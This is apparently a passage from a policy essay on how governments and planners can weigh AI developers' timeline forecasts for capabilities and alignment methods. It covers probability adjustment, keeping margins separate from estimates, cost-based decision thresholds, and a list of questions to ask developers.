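That is a good argument against a fixed multiplier. The Treasury's uplifts come from projects whose builders were nearly always too optimistic, and these uplifts can only move a date later, whereas combining probabilities can move the forecast either way. If AI tools had made each of the three chances in the example 0.95, the outside estimate would be 86 per cent and the combined forecast 84 per cent, which is higher than the developer's own.

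The recent successes came mostly where a program could check the answer or where more computing power was enough, so they justify higher chances for only some steps. The first research step in the example is hard because no program can check the work. Insiders also had failures in the same period, such as OpenAI's plan for its Superalignment team. An outsider should probably give developers' estimates more weight than a few years ago on tasks with a clear score, and about the same weight as before on everything else.

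### Capability dates and alignment dates

For a government worried about AI risks, the harmful surprises are a dangerous capability that arrives early and a safety method that arrives late. Such a government may therefore be inclined to believe developers' early dates for capabilities but doubt their dates for alignment.

Some evidence supports giving an alignment plan lower chances of success at particular steps. Alignment has no agreed test, progress on it can reverse, and a company has stronger commercial reasons to keep working on capabilities than on alignment.

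The harm a wrong forecast could do should not affect the probability. A capability does not become likelier because its early arrival would be a disaster. Using different rules to adjust estimates for capabilities and alignment research can also produce forecasts that contradict each other. The AI system that would speed up capabilities work is much the same one that OpenAI and Anthropic hope will do alignment research, so it is unlikely to arrive early for one purpose and late for the other.

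Forecasting errors also have different consequences for different people. A company that borrows billions for data centres loses most if capabilities arrive late, and a late arrival also hurts an employer who stops hiring programmers too soon. Forecasters who shaded their probabilities to suit governments would mislead these readers. It seems better to estimate both kinds of date by the same method, with different inputs where the evidence differs, and to allow for the consequences of error afterwards.

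### Adding caution separately

Suppose preparing for a dangerous capability costs a government £1 billion, and being unprepared when it arrives would cost £10 billion. The government should prepare if the chance of the capability arriving is above 10 per cent. Now suppose the government could save £1 billion by relying on a promised safety method instead of paying for a backup, but would lose £10 billion if the method were not ready. It should rely on the method only if the method has more than a 90 per cent chance of being ready.

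If the forecast for both is 37 per cent, the government should prepare for the capability and also pay for the backup. It would make the same choices at 24 or 53 per cent, so it doesn't need to settle how much weight to give the developer's estimate. It might need to if the costs were less lopsided. If being unprepared for the capability would cost only £2 billion, for example, the threshold would be 50 per cent, and the government would prepare at a forecast of 53 per cent but not at 37.

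Planners who need a date can likewise add caution by choosing how sure they want to be of meeting it. The table is based on the outsider's probability estimates for the two research steps, and on the assumptions that work on both starts now and that execution is finished by the dates shown.

| Chance that both research steps are solved | If the success rates are known | If the success rates are unknown |
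|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28 months | 36 months |
| 80% | 52 months | 127 months |

On these figures, the developer's "80 per cent" date moves from 18 months to between four and eleven years. The range is wide because nobody knows how hard the problems are. A planner who can't wait that long needs a plan that works without the research.

NASA and HM Treasury both keep safety margins separate from the estimate. NASA holds the money between its 50 and 70 per cent confidence levels outside the project, and the Treasury advises departments not to give a project its contingency directly. If instead the developer adds six months to the forecast to be safe, an adviser adds 54 per cent and a minister adds another year, nobody can tell what any of them expected. Nobody can check their calibration later either, because a deliberately late date will look like an error.

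### Questions for a developer

Answers to these questions would provide most of the inputs above. If a developer can't answer the first two, it has not yet made a forecast that anyone can check.

1. What exactly will exist on that date, at what cost, and who outside the company will decide whether it works?
2. Which parts of the plan have no working method today, and what chance do you give each of them by the date?
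3. If one of those parts fails, are the others likely to fail for the same reason? Do you have a backup that doesn't depend on the same idea?
4. Is the date what you expect, or a target to motivate your staff? Have you already added a margin?
5. By what date are you 50 per cent sure, and by what date 95? What is the chance that it happens within six months?
6. Does your 80 per cent include the chance that you run short of computing power, move the team to other work or pause for safety reasons?
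7. Which earlier milestones have slipped, and did you move the final date when they did? GAO found weapons programmes that delayed interim steps but left their delivery dates unchanged, which made the dates hard to believe.
8. Who outside the company has seen the unpublished results, including the failures, and what may they publish?
9. How many claims have you made before at this level of confidence, and how many came true? Please include the ones you quietly dropped.
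10. What result in the next six months would make you announce a later date?
11. If this is a safety method, what evidence would convince you that it had failed, and what will you do with the model if the method isn't ready?
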